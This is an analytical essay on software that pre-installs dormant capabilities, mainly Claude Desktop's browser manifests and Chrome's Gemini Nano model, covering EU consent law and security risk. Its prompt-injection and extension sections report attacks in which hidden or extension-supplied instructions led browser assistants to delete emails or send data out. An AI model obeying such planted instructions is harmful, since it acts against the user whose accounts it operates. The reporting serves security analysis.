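No published measurement shows how much convenience pre-staging adds in any of these cases. Darrow gives no figures, and the setup guides for Claude Code, 1Password, Bitwarden and KeePassXC do not report how many people give up before the connection works. Developers clearly care about the problem. In *Auto-connection for personal-files for Bitwarden Desktop*, a request concerning Bitwarden's Linux package, a developer wanted setup to be "as frictionless as possible" and objected to making users run a command to create a missing folder. But this design goal does not indicate how many users a single checkbox would deter. A vendor could find out by registering the host in advance for a random half of its new users and comparing how many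 in each half complete the connection.

### What convenience does not explain

Even a large saving would not account for the manifests Claude Desktop wrote for absent browsers. Those manifests mean that someone who installs Edge next year will find the link ready, but Claude Desktop could provide nearly the same benefit without writing them in advance. It appears to run its installation routine at every launch, so the routine could look for installed browsers each time and write a manifest when a new one appeared, which is roughly what metalleg asked of 1Password. Writing the file earlier helps only a person who installs a new browser and the extension before Claude Desktop next starts.

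Claude Code is already more selective. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it now also works with Brave, Arc, Vivaldi, Opera and similar browsers, where it looks for the extension and makes the link. An application can evidently support many browsers without assuming the user wants the link in every one.

Restoring the files has a better technical justification. An update may move the helper program or change the list of permitted extensions, and rewriting the manifest at launch keeps the connection working. It also repairs a manifest that the user deleted by accident. But the application cannot distinguish an accident from a refusal unless it gives the user another way to refuse. Bitwarden's switch is one such way, because turning the integration off deletes the manifests.

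Software can tell users about an early installation and still save them setup steps. Claude Desktop could have displayed a notice when it wrote all seven files, without requiring any extra steps. Malwarebytes similarly argued that users should at least know about such changes so they can weigh the advantages against the risks.

### Readiness and Chrome's model

Google has a stronger reason to install its model early, because Chrome uses it to detect scams, and this detection can work immediately only if the model is already installed. Someone who opens a fraudulent page does not know they need protection, so they cannot be expected to request it then. Installing the 4 GB model took more than 14 minutes on Hanff's Mac, and a person can type a card number into a fake shop much sooner than that.

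This argument only weakly supports installing Claude Desktop's manifests ahead of need. The application wrote all seven within a second, and a user who wants help with a web form can wait that long.

The security reason also does not cover every use of Gemini Nano. Someone who opens Chrome's writing helper can see that a download is in progress and decide whether to wait. For a user who has switched off scam detection, the only remaining reason to install the model early is the convenience of having other features ready.

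In practice, Google does not guarantee that Gemini Nano will be ready, either. Engadget's reporter found the model on their own laptop shortly after a Chrome update, but not on a second Mac or a colleague's laptop. A user gets no protection from a local copy if the file is missing or Chrome has deleted it to save space.

When the reporter deleted the model's folder on the first Mac, the file returned several minutes later. Chrome replaced it because the feature that needed it was still enabled. Keeping a feature ready explains this better than convenience explains the return of Claude Desktop's manifests. Users who want to remove the model permanently can turn off On-device AI in the settings.

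They can only do so if they know about the model. Google could show a notice when the download begins without delaying protection, but waiting for the user's agreement would leave people who ignored the question without the model, and some of them would later open a scam page. How much protection they would lose depends on how often the model catches scams that Chrome's other defences miss, and Google's statement to Engadget includes no figure for that.

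## The case for asking before anything is stored

In the European Union, notifying users of an early installation may not be enough, because the law often requires their consent first. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the EU's law on privacy in electronic communications, is best known for cookie banners, but it covers far more than cookies. A company may not store information on a user's device, or read information already there, unless the user has consented or one of two exemptions applies. Hanff bases his legal case against Anthropic on this rule, and in That Privacy Guy he calls the installation of the bridge "a direct breach" of it.

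### The terms of the rule

*Article 5 Confidentiality of the communications* covers "the storing of information, or the gaining of access to information already stored" in a user's terminal equipment. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, reads these words broadly. It first released its *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023) as a draft for consultation and adopted the final version in October 2024. The final version has three criteria instead of the draft's four, according to Hunton's *EDPB adopts guidelines on scope of ePrivacy Directive*, but Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) calls the changes minimal. The guidelines show how regulators interpret the rule but do not bind the courts.

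Storing means placing information on any physical medium that is part of the device. The EDPB sets no minimum size or duration, so a file of a few hundred bytes counts, and so does data held only briefly in working memory. Companies usually store data through software rather than writing to someone's disk directly, and the EDPB treats this as storage by the company that gave the instruction, regardless of who made or installed the software. This matters for the manifest, which doesn't have to be downloaded as a file because Claude Desktop creates it on the Mac, following instructions that Anthropic wrote.

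Gaining access to stored information is a separate trigger. A company gains access by taking active steps to obtain the information, for instance by distributing software that sends data back over the network. If one company stores the information and another reads it, each needs its own justification.

Terminal equipment includes laptops, phones and connected cars, but not a device that only relays other people's data. The user doesn't have to own the equipment, so a work laptop counts. The draft guidelines also required a connection to a public communications network, which any ordinary computer on the internet has.

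Consent means the same as in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the user must express it by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Before asking, the company must provide "clear and comprehensive information", including the purpose.

One exemption covers storage or access whose sole purpose is to transmit a communication over a network. It is of little use here because native messaging carries messages between two programs on the same computer, and a stored model transmits nothing. The more important one is the strictly necessary exemption, which covers whatever a provider strictly needs to supply an online service "explicitly requested by the subscriber or user".

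The EDPB left both exemptions out of its guidelines, but its predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, examined them in a 2012 opinion on cookies. The Working Party asked whether the function the user requested would fail without the cookie, and it judged necessity from the user's point of view, not the provider's. If regulators apply the same test to installed software, a vendor cannot rely on the exemption merely because a file makes its product easier to set up.

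### What counts as a yes

The leading case on consent began with a lottery that the German online gaming company Planet49 ran in 2013. Planet49 asked entrants for their names and addresses and showed them two checkboxes. The first, left empty, let sponsors contact them with offers. The second was already ticked and let Planet49 set cookies that tracked their browsing on advertising partners' websites. A consumer federation sued, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret the directive.

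In *Planet49* (2019), the CJEU held that a pre-ticked box which users must untick to refuse is not valid consent. Consent requires active behaviour, and nobody can tell whether a person who left the tick in place agreed to it or even saw it. The court also considered the history of Article 5(3), which originally gave users a right to refuse cookies. In 2009 the EU replaced that right with a requirement that users consent.

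This makes it hard for Google to treat Chrome's On-device AI switch as a source of consent. Parisa Tabriz told Hanff that users could opt out, which is close to the rule before 2009. Much like the ticked box, the switch is on until somebody turns it off, and it is harder to notice because it sits in the browser's settings rather than on a form the user is filling in.

The list of logins that users can import into Claude Cowork's browser is a less clear case. Anthropic now ticks every site in advance, though the user must still confirm the import. But Planet49's entrants also pressed a button to take part in the lottery, and the CJEU held that this was not enough to show consent to the cookies. Anthropic could argue instead that the user explicitly requested an import, which would justify copying the logins the user meant to bring, but not a bank login they overlooked.

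### Why an idle file is enough

The German court also asked whether it mattered that the stored information was personal data, and the CJEU answered that it did not. Article 5(3) refers to "information" without qualification, and it aims to protect the user's private sphere, which includes the device itself. The cookies in the case did involve personal data, but the court's answer was general. The EDPB gives the example of a virus. Storing one on somebody's computer intrudes on their private sphere even if it never touches personal data.

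Under Article 5(3), storing and gaining access are alternatives, so a company can breach the rule by storing a file that nobody ever reads or runs. Hanff therefore does not need to show that the bridge is spyware, or that any data passed through it, to make this part of his case. European law differs here from Darrow's view that an idle file is not enough for a privacy claim, though Darrow does not discuss Article 5(3).

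A vendor could object that the rule was meant for surveillance, but this narrower reading is of limited help to Anthropic. The directive's preamble mentions spyware, web bugs and hidden identifiers that enter a device to read information, hide it there or trace what the user does. An idle configuration file does none of this. However, the preamble also covers "other similar devices" and would allow them only for legitimate purposes and with the user's knowledge, and most people with Claude Desktop did not know about the manifests.

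The breadth of the rule is a more serious problem. Mondaq warns that the EDPB's wide reading of storage, information and access may have unintended consequences. Ordinary software constantly writes temporary files, settings and updates. If each counts as storage, and working memory does too, then nearly everything a computer does needs either consent or an exemption. Few people would want a prompt for every temporary file, so a sensible result depends on how much the user's original request covers.

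### Applying the test to four items

**A helper program inside the application.** Somebody who downloads Claude Desktop has asked for an application to chat with and give tasks to. Installing it is an active choice, and no reasonable person expects the maker to list every file in the package. Most applications contain parts that a particular user never needs, such as translations into other languages. On the reading most favorable to vendors, choosing an application covers its ordinary components. A lawyer could reach that result by treating installation as consent to the whole package, or by treating the components as part of the requested service.

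The argument has limits, because the CJEU required in *Planet49* that consent be specific. A vendor could not include an advertising tracker in the package and treat the click on Install as consent to it. The browser helper is also not strictly necessary for every user, since chatting works without it. But the helper serves the product that the user chose, stays inside the application's own folder and is removed with it, so asking about it separately would benefit the user very little.

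**A manifest in another vendor's browser folder.** Article 5(3) protects the user's device, not the browser maker's property, so Brave's ownership of the folder doesn't affect whether the manifest counts as storage. It does matter to whether the user asked for the manifest, because a person who installs a chat application has not explicitly requested a change to their browser, let alone to a browser they don't have.

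The manifest is also unnecessary at that point, since Claude Desktop can chat without it. Once the user asks for browser control in Chrome, one manifest in Chrome's folder becomes strictly necessary, because Chrome cannot start the helper without it. The copies for the other six browsers are still not strictly necessary. Claude Code already waits until the user asks for browser control before it installs a manifest.

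Anthropic could reply that browser control is one of Claude Desktop's functions, and that the manifest is an ordinary component that browser makers require vendors to keep outside the application. This would be a good argument for a password manager, but it is much weaker for Claude Desktop, because the user must have *explicitly* requested the service, and many people who want a chatbot have not asked for anything in their browser.

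Hanff goes further in That Privacy Guy and complains that each write of the manifests was a separate breach. He counts eighteen occasions between 9 March and 27 April 2026 on which Claude Desktop wrote the files, each 411 bytes long. Writing a file again is storing it again, so the claim has a basis in the text, but neither *Planet49* nor the EDPB's guidelines address how to count repeated writes of the same file. The dates matter more than the number, because Hanff says the writes continued after he sent Anthropic his written demand on 21 April, and from then on the company could hardly assume that he agreed.

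A Chrome user has asked for a web browser, and pages load without Gemini Nano, a 4 GB model. If the user opens the writing helper, which runs on the model, the download becomes necessary for something they requested. If a web page triggers the download, whether it is necessary depends on whether the user asked that page for a summary or the page called the function unprompted. In the second case, the website's operator may also be responsible, since the EDPB attributes storage to whoever gives the instruction.

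Google has a better argument on security grounds. People reasonably expect a browser to warn them about dangerous websites, so scam detection may be part of the service they requested. In its 2012 opinion, the Working Party accepted a similar argument for cookies that protect a requested service, such as those that detect repeated failed logins. But Article 5(3) currently has no exemption for security as such, so Google would still have to show that storing the model is strictly necessary. That is hard to show when Chrome deletes the model to make room for other files.

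The exemption also refers to an "information society service", which EU law defines as one that a provider supplies at a distance. A model that runs entirely on the user's own computer fits this definition poorly. If a court applied the definition strictly, Google would need consent even for useful local features.

When a user lets an application use the microphone, macOS stores the answer. The user has asked for this, and the system cannot apply the choice later without storing it. An application that later checks whether it has permission is probably gaining access to stored information. The EDPB quotes earlier guidance that applied the rule even to reading a fixed hardware address through the operating system. But if the user has pressed a record button, the check is clearly necessary.

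Background services are less straightforward, because approving one daemon also approves every other helper in the application. A user who allowed an update service might also have approved a program that indexes documents. If the vendor needed consent to store information for indexing, that approval would be poor evidence of it. Article 5(3) also has little bearing on how much a permission allows a program to do. It applies to the record on the disk, which is the same size whether the program checks for updates or reads every document.

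### Agreeing to abilities that do not exist yet

If a vendor asked one question at installation to cover everything, the user's consent would be active but would almost certainly fail the other conditions. For instance, Example Assistant, the imaginary application from earlier, could ask the user to click a button to accept "components for current and future features".

Consent must relate to a particular purpose, and the CJEU held that agreeing to something else does not count as consent. Consent must also be informed, meaning that the user can easily work out the consequences and understand how the technology works. For Planet49's cookies, this included knowing how long they would operate and whether third parties could read them. A user cannot work out the consequences of a feature that the vendor has not yet designed.

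In a better request, the vendor would tell the user that Example Assistant can read and fill in pages in Chrome when they ask it to, including on sites where they are signed in. The vendor would also explain that allowing this adds a file to Chrome's folder, name the extensions that can use the link and show how to remove it. The user could then judge what they were accepting, even though neither they nor the vendor could list every page the assistant would visit.

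The user need not consent to each action separately. Under the GDPR's preamble, consent should cover all processing for the same purpose, and where there are several purposes, the user should consent to all of them. Filling in a hotel form and filling in a tax form can both fall within "carry out the tasks I give you in Chrome". Monitoring the user's pages overnight to suggest new tasks serves a different purpose, as does sending the pages' contents to another company. Some changes will fall in between. If the assistant starts doing scheduled tasks, the user sets the schedule but may not have expected the assistant to act in their accounts while they were asleep.

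The freedom to refuse also matters. Under the GDPR, a court must consider whether a company makes its service conditional on consent to processing that the service does not need. The CJEU left this question open in *Planet49* because the German court had not asked it. A chat application that would not start unless the user accepted browser control would raise the same question.

Storage is lawful only if the user "has given" consent, so consent must come first, and a later yes does not legalise earlier storage. Hanff argues in That Privacy Guy that someone who installs the Claude extension agrees to the extension, not to a bridge that is already on the disk and also reaches browsers they were not asked about. He is right about the period before installation, but a vendor could obtain valid consent for the future if it described the bridge clearly when the user installs the extension. Chrome's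 present warning is too vague for that. Many users will never install the extension, so they will not give even this later consent.

Updates create the opposite problem by making a valid consent too narrow. Hanff objects that nothing in the installation limits what future versions of the extension may request through the bridge, and that an update could give the helper new abilities with no visible step. The manifest can stay the same while an update lets the program it points to do much more. Storing the new version for a new purpose would require new consent, but neither the browser nor the manifest would alert the user to the change.

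Article 5(3) works less well when an AI model improves on the vendor's servers. Suppose an assistant that could once complete a two-page form can now rearrange a week of travel across six websites. The vendor may have stored nothing new on the device, and the purpose is still to carry out tasks the user gives it, so the original consent probably remains valid. But the user gave that consent when the assistant could do far less, and might have answered differently had they known what it would later be able to do.

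### Data protection by default

Article 25 of the GDPR covers the design of systems that process personal data. It applies to the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. By default, the controller may process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This limits how much data it collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can see them.

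An idle manifest does not normally trigger this duty, because nobody is processing personal data through it. Article 25 also requires controllers to build in protection when they decide on the means of processing, before any data arrive. A company designing a bridge to read signed-in web pages must therefore think about safeguards early. But that requirement relates to processing the company plans, so it is a weak basis for objecting to a file on the computer of somebody who never uses the feature.

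The duty matters once the bridge is in use, because web pages contain names, messages and medical appointments. If a user wants help with one form, a default that opens every tab to the assistant collects more than the task needs. A browser that starts without the user's logins, as Claude Cowork's does, is much closer to what Article 25 requires, while an import list with every login ticked in advance is harder to defend.

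How the GDPR applies to a local model depends on where the data go. If Chrome processes a user's text on the computer and Google never receives it, Google may not be the controller of that processing, and the GDPR does not cover what people do for purely personal purposes. Its preamble encourages software makers to consider data protection in their designs, but making software does not in itself subject them to Article 25. Google could therefore face little risk under Article 25 over the 4 GB file and still need consent to store it under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive.

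### The Digital Omnibus

EU governments and the European Parliament are considering changes to Article 5(3). On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's data and cybersecurity laws. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, after a first attempt failed two weeks earlier.

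As of December 2026, the proposal is not law. Parliament must adopt its own position before talks can begin, and it had more than a thousand amendments to deal with (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described Parliament's political camps as still far apart. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The Council's text would then give member states 24 months after it enters into force to change their national laws, so the present rule could remain in effect in some countries until 2029 or later. The heads of government had wanted agreement on every omnibus package by the end of 2026 (Council of the EU, June 2026).

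The Commission wanted to divide the rule in two. A new Article 88a of the GDPR would apply where an individual's device was involved and the information was personal data or led to the processing of personal data. Article 5(3) would still cover everything else. This split would be awkward for dormant capabilities. A manifest contains no personal data, and whether it "leads to" any processing might depend on whether the user ever installs the extension. The vendor would have to know whether the user would install it before it could tell which law governed the file.

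The Council rejected this division. *EU Council text lists 6 cookie purposes that would need no consent* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the Council's version, which keeps a single rule in Article 5(3) for all information, personal or not. Storage without consent would be lawful only where it is "solely related to and strictly necessary for" one or more of six purposes. Three concern counting audiences or measuring advertising. The others are transmission, a service the user explicitly requested, and technical security.

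In Cornelißen's summary, the exemption for a requested service includes that service's functions, and the security exemption covers both the service and the device. Both details could help vendors. In an earlier note, the presidency of the Council of the EU reported broader support among governments for exempting security than for moving the rules into the GDPR. But in May, BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* called the exemptions in the Council's drafts extremely narrow.

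| Item | Under the present rule | Under the Commission's proposal | Under the Council's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper program inside the application | The choice to install probably covers it | Little change | The reference to a service's functions strengthens the vendor's case |
| Manifest in another vendor's folder | Needs consent until the user asks for browser control | Unclear which law applies while the link is idle | Still needs consent until the user asks; copies for absent browsers remain hard to justify |
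| 4 GB model | Needs consent unless a requested feature requires it; security is arguable | The file contains no data about the user, so the present rule might still apply | A security exemption becomes available, but Google would have to meet its conditions |
| Permission recorded by the operating system | The user's own request covers it | Little change | Little change |

Gemini Nano would be the main test of the security exemption. It detects scams, but it also helps people write and handles requests from web pages, so Google could struggle to show that the download is "solely related" to security. It is also unclear whether a fake shop threatens a device's technical security, since the shop deceives the user and may leave the device untouched.

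The Council would also let users refuse with one click and make companies wait at least four months before asking again for the same purpose. The Commission had proposed six months. The drafters had websites in mind, but if the rule also covers desktop software, tools such as Claude Code, which can offer the browser link once per session, would have to stop offering it for at least four months after a user declines.

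## The case that unused access is already a security risk

Suppose Anthropic had asked every Claude Desktop user for permission to write its manifests, and many had agreed but never used the browser feature. That would have resolved the consent problem, but the manifests would still be on those users' disks, and an attacker who found a way to exploit them could do so regardless of consent. The security objection to dormant capabilities is therefore separate from the legal one. Consent can entitle a vendor to install something without making it safe, and unused access carries some risk with no benefit.

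This objection rests on the principle of least privilege. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave its standard statement in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which recommends that every program and every user work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They compared it to the military rule of "need-to-know". Limiting privileges reduces the damage a program can do when it goes wrong. It also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, which makes unintended uses less likely, and if somebody does misuse a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to check.

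Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to refuse access unless somebody had explicitly granted it. Mistakes in such a system tend to cause refused requests, which people notice and report. In a system that allows access by default, a mistake allows access that should have been refused, and this can go unnoticed for years.

The principle of least privilege doesn't show how large a risk is, and neither does the size of the attack surface, which counts entry points but not how hard each one is to use. Even a tiny risk is a bad trade for someone who will never connect Claude to a browser, but a week of it might be worth a saved click to someone who will connect it next week. Criminals have harmed people with some attack techniques, researchers have demonstrated others only on test machines, and some exist only as arguments. Hanff puts the dangers he lists from the bridge in the last group,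 calling them "threat scenarios" in That Privacy Guy.

### How much granted access goes unused

Software has long held more access than it needs. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt et al., 2011) compared the permissions that 940 Android applications requested with the system functions they could call. About a third of the applications requested permissions they did not need, often because the developers had misread poor documentation.

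More recent figures from cloud computing are far more extreme. Microsoft reported in 2023 that accounts on the major cloud platforms used only 1% of the permissions granted to them, and the security company Sysdig put the share at 2% in 2024. Both companies sell tools that find and remove excess permissions. Cloud platforms also divide access into thousands of separate permissions and grant them in large bundles, so the share used would be higher on a Mac, where an application might hold five permissions and use three.

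None of these studies covers links between desktop applications and browsers. For Claude Desktop, the useful figure would be the share of people with the manifest who ever install the extension, which Anthropic is best placed to measure.

### What an attacker gains from the bridge

In Hanff's main scenario, an attacker takes over one of the three extensions that the manifest permits, perhaps by hijacking Anthropic's developer account or getting a malicious update into the Chrome Web Store. He argues that once that extension reaches the browser, the attacker can run code outside the sandbox. Without the manifest, the attacker would first have to write one, which "either prompts the user or requires privilege escalation".

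His own audit contradicts this last step. Claude Desktop wrote seven manifests without any prompt, in folders that belong to the user's account. Any other program running under that account could do the same, and could read the user's files without a browser. The bridge is of very little use to an attacker who already has such a program on the machine.

But an extension cannot write a manifest, because it is confined to the browser. An attacker who controls only a permitted extension therefore does gain something if the manifest is already there, and Hanff's argument is sound if limited to this case.

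| What the attacker controls | What the registered bridge adds |
|---|---|
| A program running as the user | Almost nothing, since the program could write its own manifest |
| Claude Desktop's updates | Almost nothing, since the attacker's code would run as the user anyway |
| A permitted extension | A route to the helper program that the extension could not create by itself |
| Some other extension | No direct route, since Chrome refuses it, but perhaps an indirect one through a permitted extension |
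| Text on a web page | Nothing without a permitted extension; with one, perhaps a route from the browser to the computer |

Hanff lists a compromised build pipeline at Anthropic as one way to take over an extension. The manifest would help an attacker get out of the browser if they poisoned an update to the extension, but they wouldn't need to go through the browser if they poisoned an update to Claude Desktop instead.

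The attacker must next get a permitted extension into the browser. A malicious update from the store reaches only people who already have the extension, so it would not have affected Hanff, who had none. Antiy adds that Chrome's signing and store rules prevent attackers from publishing a fake extension under one of the permitted identifiers. They would have to trick people into installing it from somewhere else.

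However, users do not always choose their extensions. *Sneaky malware can force rogue extensions onto Chrome and Edge* (Cubbins, 2026) describes malware that installs extensions without consent to steal passwords and online banking credentials. This weakens Darrow's argument that an extension always reflects a choice by the user. It lends much less support to Hanff's scenario, because malware that can force an extension into Chrome is already running on the computer and could register its own helper program.

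Hanff's claim about running code also goes further than the evidence. Chrome starts only the program that the manifest points to. A hostile extension could send messages to Anthropic's helper, but it could not replace the helper with the attacker's code. The damage would depend on which requests the helper accepts and whether it has a flaw that a malformed message could exploit. Antiy considered remote intrusion through the bridge theoretically feasible, but it deduced the chain of attack rather than carrying it out.

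The extra risk from registering early therefore falls mainly on people who have both Claude Desktop and the extension but never asked for the two to be connected. This group could still be large, though it is much smaller than Hanff's "every machine Anthropic has touched". People who want the connection would have the manifest anyway, and for those without the extension, the bridge stays unusable until something else goes wrong.

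He also objects that a manifest applies to a whole browser, so it reaches every profile, including those that people create to keep work apart from private life. But only a profile that contains a permitted extension can call the helper. Another of his objections is that the manifest gives Brave users, who may have chosen Brave for its security, the same exposure as Chrome users. This is true once they install the extension in Brave, but before that the manifest makes little difference.

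His complaint about auditing is stronger, and it does not depend on an attacker. He found no screen in macOS, the browser or Claude Desktop that lists registered hosts, so users have to know where the files are to check them. Antiy adds that the helper exchanges messages without opening a network connection, so a firewall would not detect them. Process monitors can show the helper while it runs, since it is an ordinary process, although Antiy claims they cannot. Still, Saltzer and Schroeder wanted few privileged programs partly so that people could check them all, which is hard without a list.

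### Prompt injection

Prompt injection requires no malicious software on the user's machine. It works because an assistant does not reliably distinguish the text it is reading from the instructions it should follow. Hanff cites two success rates for such attacks, 23.6% and 11.2%, and concludes that the feature installed on every Claude Desktop user's laptop can be compromised about one time in four.

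Both figures come from Anthropic's August 2025 announcement of Claude for Chrome and concern the extension, not the bridge. Anthropic tested the extension on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. In one, Claude followed instructions in an email disguised as a security message and deleted the user's emails without asking. Attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases with no safeguards. With safeguards, the rate fell to 11.2% when Claude worked autonomously. Anthropic also tested four kinds of browser-specific attack, such as instructions in invisible form fields, and reported that new safeguards reduced their success rate from 35.7% to zero.

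"One time in four" is therefore the rate for a version without protection, and Hanff applies it to people who had not installed the extension at all. Both this rate and the lower one measure how often an attack succeeds once the assistant encounters it, so a user's risk also depends on how many pages carry attacks. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 11.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in six attempts would be 1 − 0.888⁶, or about 51%.

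In November 2025 Anthropic reported a much lower rate, about 1%, for the extension with its Claude Opus 4.5 model and newer safeguards. The simulated attacker in this test combined and adapted several known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but the improvement is probably real because an attacker who adapts is harder to stop than a fixed list of cases. Anthropic still called 1% a meaningful risk and said that no browser agent was immune. It has since released newer models, so these rates do not describe the current extension.

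The bridge could make a successful injection worse. An assistant confined to the browser can already do serious damage on sites where the user is signed in. If it can also reach a program outside the browser, the attack might extend to the computer, although nobody has demonstrated this with Anthropic's bridge. Messages travel both ways, so hidden instructions in a document opened in Claude Desktop might also lead to actions in the browser. Anthropic reduces that risk by requiring users to enable the browser connection in each conversation, which leaves most conversations with no link to misuse.

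Vendors can also apply least privilege to an assistant while it is working. Google describes a design for Chrome's own agent in which a separate component selects the sites relevant to each task. The agent can read only those sites, and it can click or type on only some of them. An agent deceived by a page still cannot send what it has read to any other site, so this limit doesn't depend on the model recognising every attack.

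### Extensions that give orders to an assistant

The list in a manifest controls which extensions may start the helper, but not who gives instructions to those extensions. According to Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, Gal Weizman of Forever Security showed in September 2026 that a single malicious extension could take control of AI assistants in five products, including Google's Gemini in Chrome and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. The extension could give an assistant complete instructions, so an attacker did not have to hide a few words in a page and hope the assistant would obey them.

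The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) says that some of the demonstrations could access files, sensors and browser data. Trent reports that in others the assistant summarised the user's emails and sent the summary out. Google and Microsoft have released fixes, and other vendors paid Weizman for the findings. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also described how an extension with basic permissions could take over Chrome's Gemini panel, a flaw Google fixed in January 2026. This is probably the Chrome part of the same research, so the two accounts should not count as independent evidence.

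These exposures have been demonstrated, but they require the user to already have a malicious extension, which is a realistic condition. Cubbins (2026), in *19 browser extensions were caught stripping browser security to steal passwords*, reported on Chrome and Edge extensions that disabled security controls and took saved logins. Those extensions did harm without any AI assistant or native messaging bridge. An assistant gives such an extension more power, because the assistant can read, plan and act in the user's accounts.

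In November 2025 the browser security company SquareX accused Perplexity of building a similar weakness into Comet, its AI browser. SquareX had found a little-documented interface that let Perplexity's built-in extensions run commands on the user's computer. Other browsers allow this only through a registered host. To demonstrate the danger, SquareX used an extension that impersonated one of Perplexity's own to run ransomware on a test machine.

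Perplexity called the research false. It said that someone would have to turn on developer mode and load the malicious extension manually, and that users had to set up and approve local commands themselves. SquareX replied that its demonstration had run without that approval, and that an attacker might reach the interface in other ways, such as by compromising Perplexity's website. SquareX later reported that Perplexity had disabled the interface in an update without announcing it.

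Both companies have a point. Perplexity was right that the demonstration started from a favourable position, which is also the main weakness in Hanff's scenario. But its objection was about how hard the interface was to reach and didn't explain why every Comet user needed it. If Perplexity could switch the interface off at short notice, few people can have depended on it, and under least privilege it should have been off from the start.

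Attackers sometimes have a much easier route. In 2019 a researcher found that ordinary websites could, without any extension, contact a hidden web server that Zoom had installed on Macs. Anthropic's bridge is much safer in this respect because web pages cannot call it directly.

### Websites that use Chrome's model

Web pages can call Chrome's on-device model directly. Bogadi (2026), in *Intent to Ship*, announced that Google planned to open the Prompt API to websites in Chrome 148. The API lets developers send free-form requests to the model, and Google expected them to use it for tasks such as captioning images, transcribing audio and extracting information. Extensions already had access. The API would be on for all users, though organisations could block it.

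TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* reports that once the model is installed, any site with an encrypted connection can run it, and that Chrome shows no consent prompt or sign of use and sets no rate limit. TrendAI is a security company with products to sell, but other accounts support its main finding. The developer Vivian Voss also describes access without a prompt or a rate limit, and Mint Security says that the interface has been open to every site by default since May 2026. Google's announcement is consistent with this, since it mentions controls for organisations but no permission request for users.

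This finding concerns what websites can do, not how many do it or whether anyone has been harmed. The model processes only the text, images or sound that the site supplies, so the certain effect is that the site uses the visitor's processor and battery. The model may also leak information. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* warns that one model will serve several purposes and that side channels (indirect clues that could reveal something about earlier inputs) are likely to exist.

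More serious problems can arise when a developer gives the model tools. Mint Security built two small browser agents as Chrome extensions, which ran on every page and could fill in forms, click and make web requests. It found that the small model's poor reasoning and short memory changed how users could be compromised but did not prevent it. Mint Security built these extensions for the test, so the result does not show that existing extensions have the same problem.

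Some of these risks were known before the release. Bogadi's announcement recorded that Mozilla opposed the interface. Rick Byers, a Chromium reviewer, noted that 14 issues raised after a review by the web's technical architecture group were still open. He thought many reflected inherent risks that Google should accept and learn from after release. Opera is trying a more cautious approach in its preview of a comparable feature, which gives users separate permissions for each site (Vargas, 2026, *Opera wants websites to run AI on your laptop*).

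Websites can also learn something about a computer just by checking whether it can run the model. Chrome's summarising function needs a fairly powerful machine, so the result places the computer above or below a hardware threshold. DataDome's *How Chrome’s New AI Web APIs Are Enabling Hardware Fingerprinting* explains how this helps with fingerprinting, which means recognising a device by its combination of technical characteristics. DataDome, which sells bot-detection software, uses such results to catch programs that misreport the device they run on.

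In DataDome's traffic, 4% of visits came from devices that could run the summariser and 50% from devices that could not, while 46% gave no defined answer. Among visits with a definite answer, about one in fourteen came from a device that could run it, so the check supplies about 0.4 bits of information on average. Each bit halves the number of devices a visitor could be using, and singling out one device among a billion takes about 30 bits. The check cannot identify anyone by itself, but trackers combine many such clues.

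A site can learn more about a device by running the model and timing it. DataDome measured how soon the first output appeared and how quickly the rest followed, and found the results fairly stable on the same hardware. It still calls the method highly experimental, because heat, power settings and other running programs affect the speed. Deleting the 4 GB model from the disk would stop the timing but not the simpler availability check, because Chrome can still report that the model is downloadable.

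The check can even trigger the download in a fresh profile, which might be what happened during Hanff's April audit. Google also says that use of the interface may be one of the conditions for keeping the model. If calls from websites count as use, a tracking script could help keep the model on the disk of someone who never uses it.

In October, Hanff (2026) said on Mastodon that trackers had begun to use Chrome's AI interface. He had looked at 100 of the leading English-language content sites and said that around 30% were using it for fingerprinting, Google advertising or both, without the consent that EU law requires. His post does not list the sites, describe how he detected the calls or give separate figures for the two purposes.

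The claim is plausible. Voss cites a 2025 study that found established fingerprinting techniques on roughly 13% of the top 20,000 websites, and the biggest content sites tend to carry more advertising than most. But detecting a call is much easier than showing its purpose. A news site might check for the model to decide whether to display a "Summarise" button, and its call would look the same as a tracker's. The thirty sites might also share one advertising company's script, in which case that company's decision would explain the whole figure.

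Other researchers could settle much of this. Verna, Jha and colleagues measured the use of an earlier set of Chrome interfaces, Google's Privacy Sandbox for advertising. They recorded calls during weekly visits to the 10,000 most popular websites and took the visitors' consent into account. The same approach would show how many sites call the AI interface before anyone has agreed to it and which companies' scripts make the calls. To learn why a site makes the calls, researchers would also have to check whether it offers an AI feature or sends the answer to a tracking company.

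## Other laws, and who enforces them

On 27 April 2026 Alexander Hanff complained about Claude Desktop's manifests to Malta's Information and Data Protection Commissioner. Within two weeks the regulator told him that it could not investigate Anthropic under Malta's ePrivacy rules because the company has no establishment there. It did not address whether the manifests were lawful. Hanff published the letters in That Privacy Guy.

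### The complaint in Malta

Hanff relied on the GDPR, which covers the processing of personal data, and on the Maltese regulations that implement the ePrivacy Directive, which cover storage on a user's device. Nearly all of his evidence is about storage.

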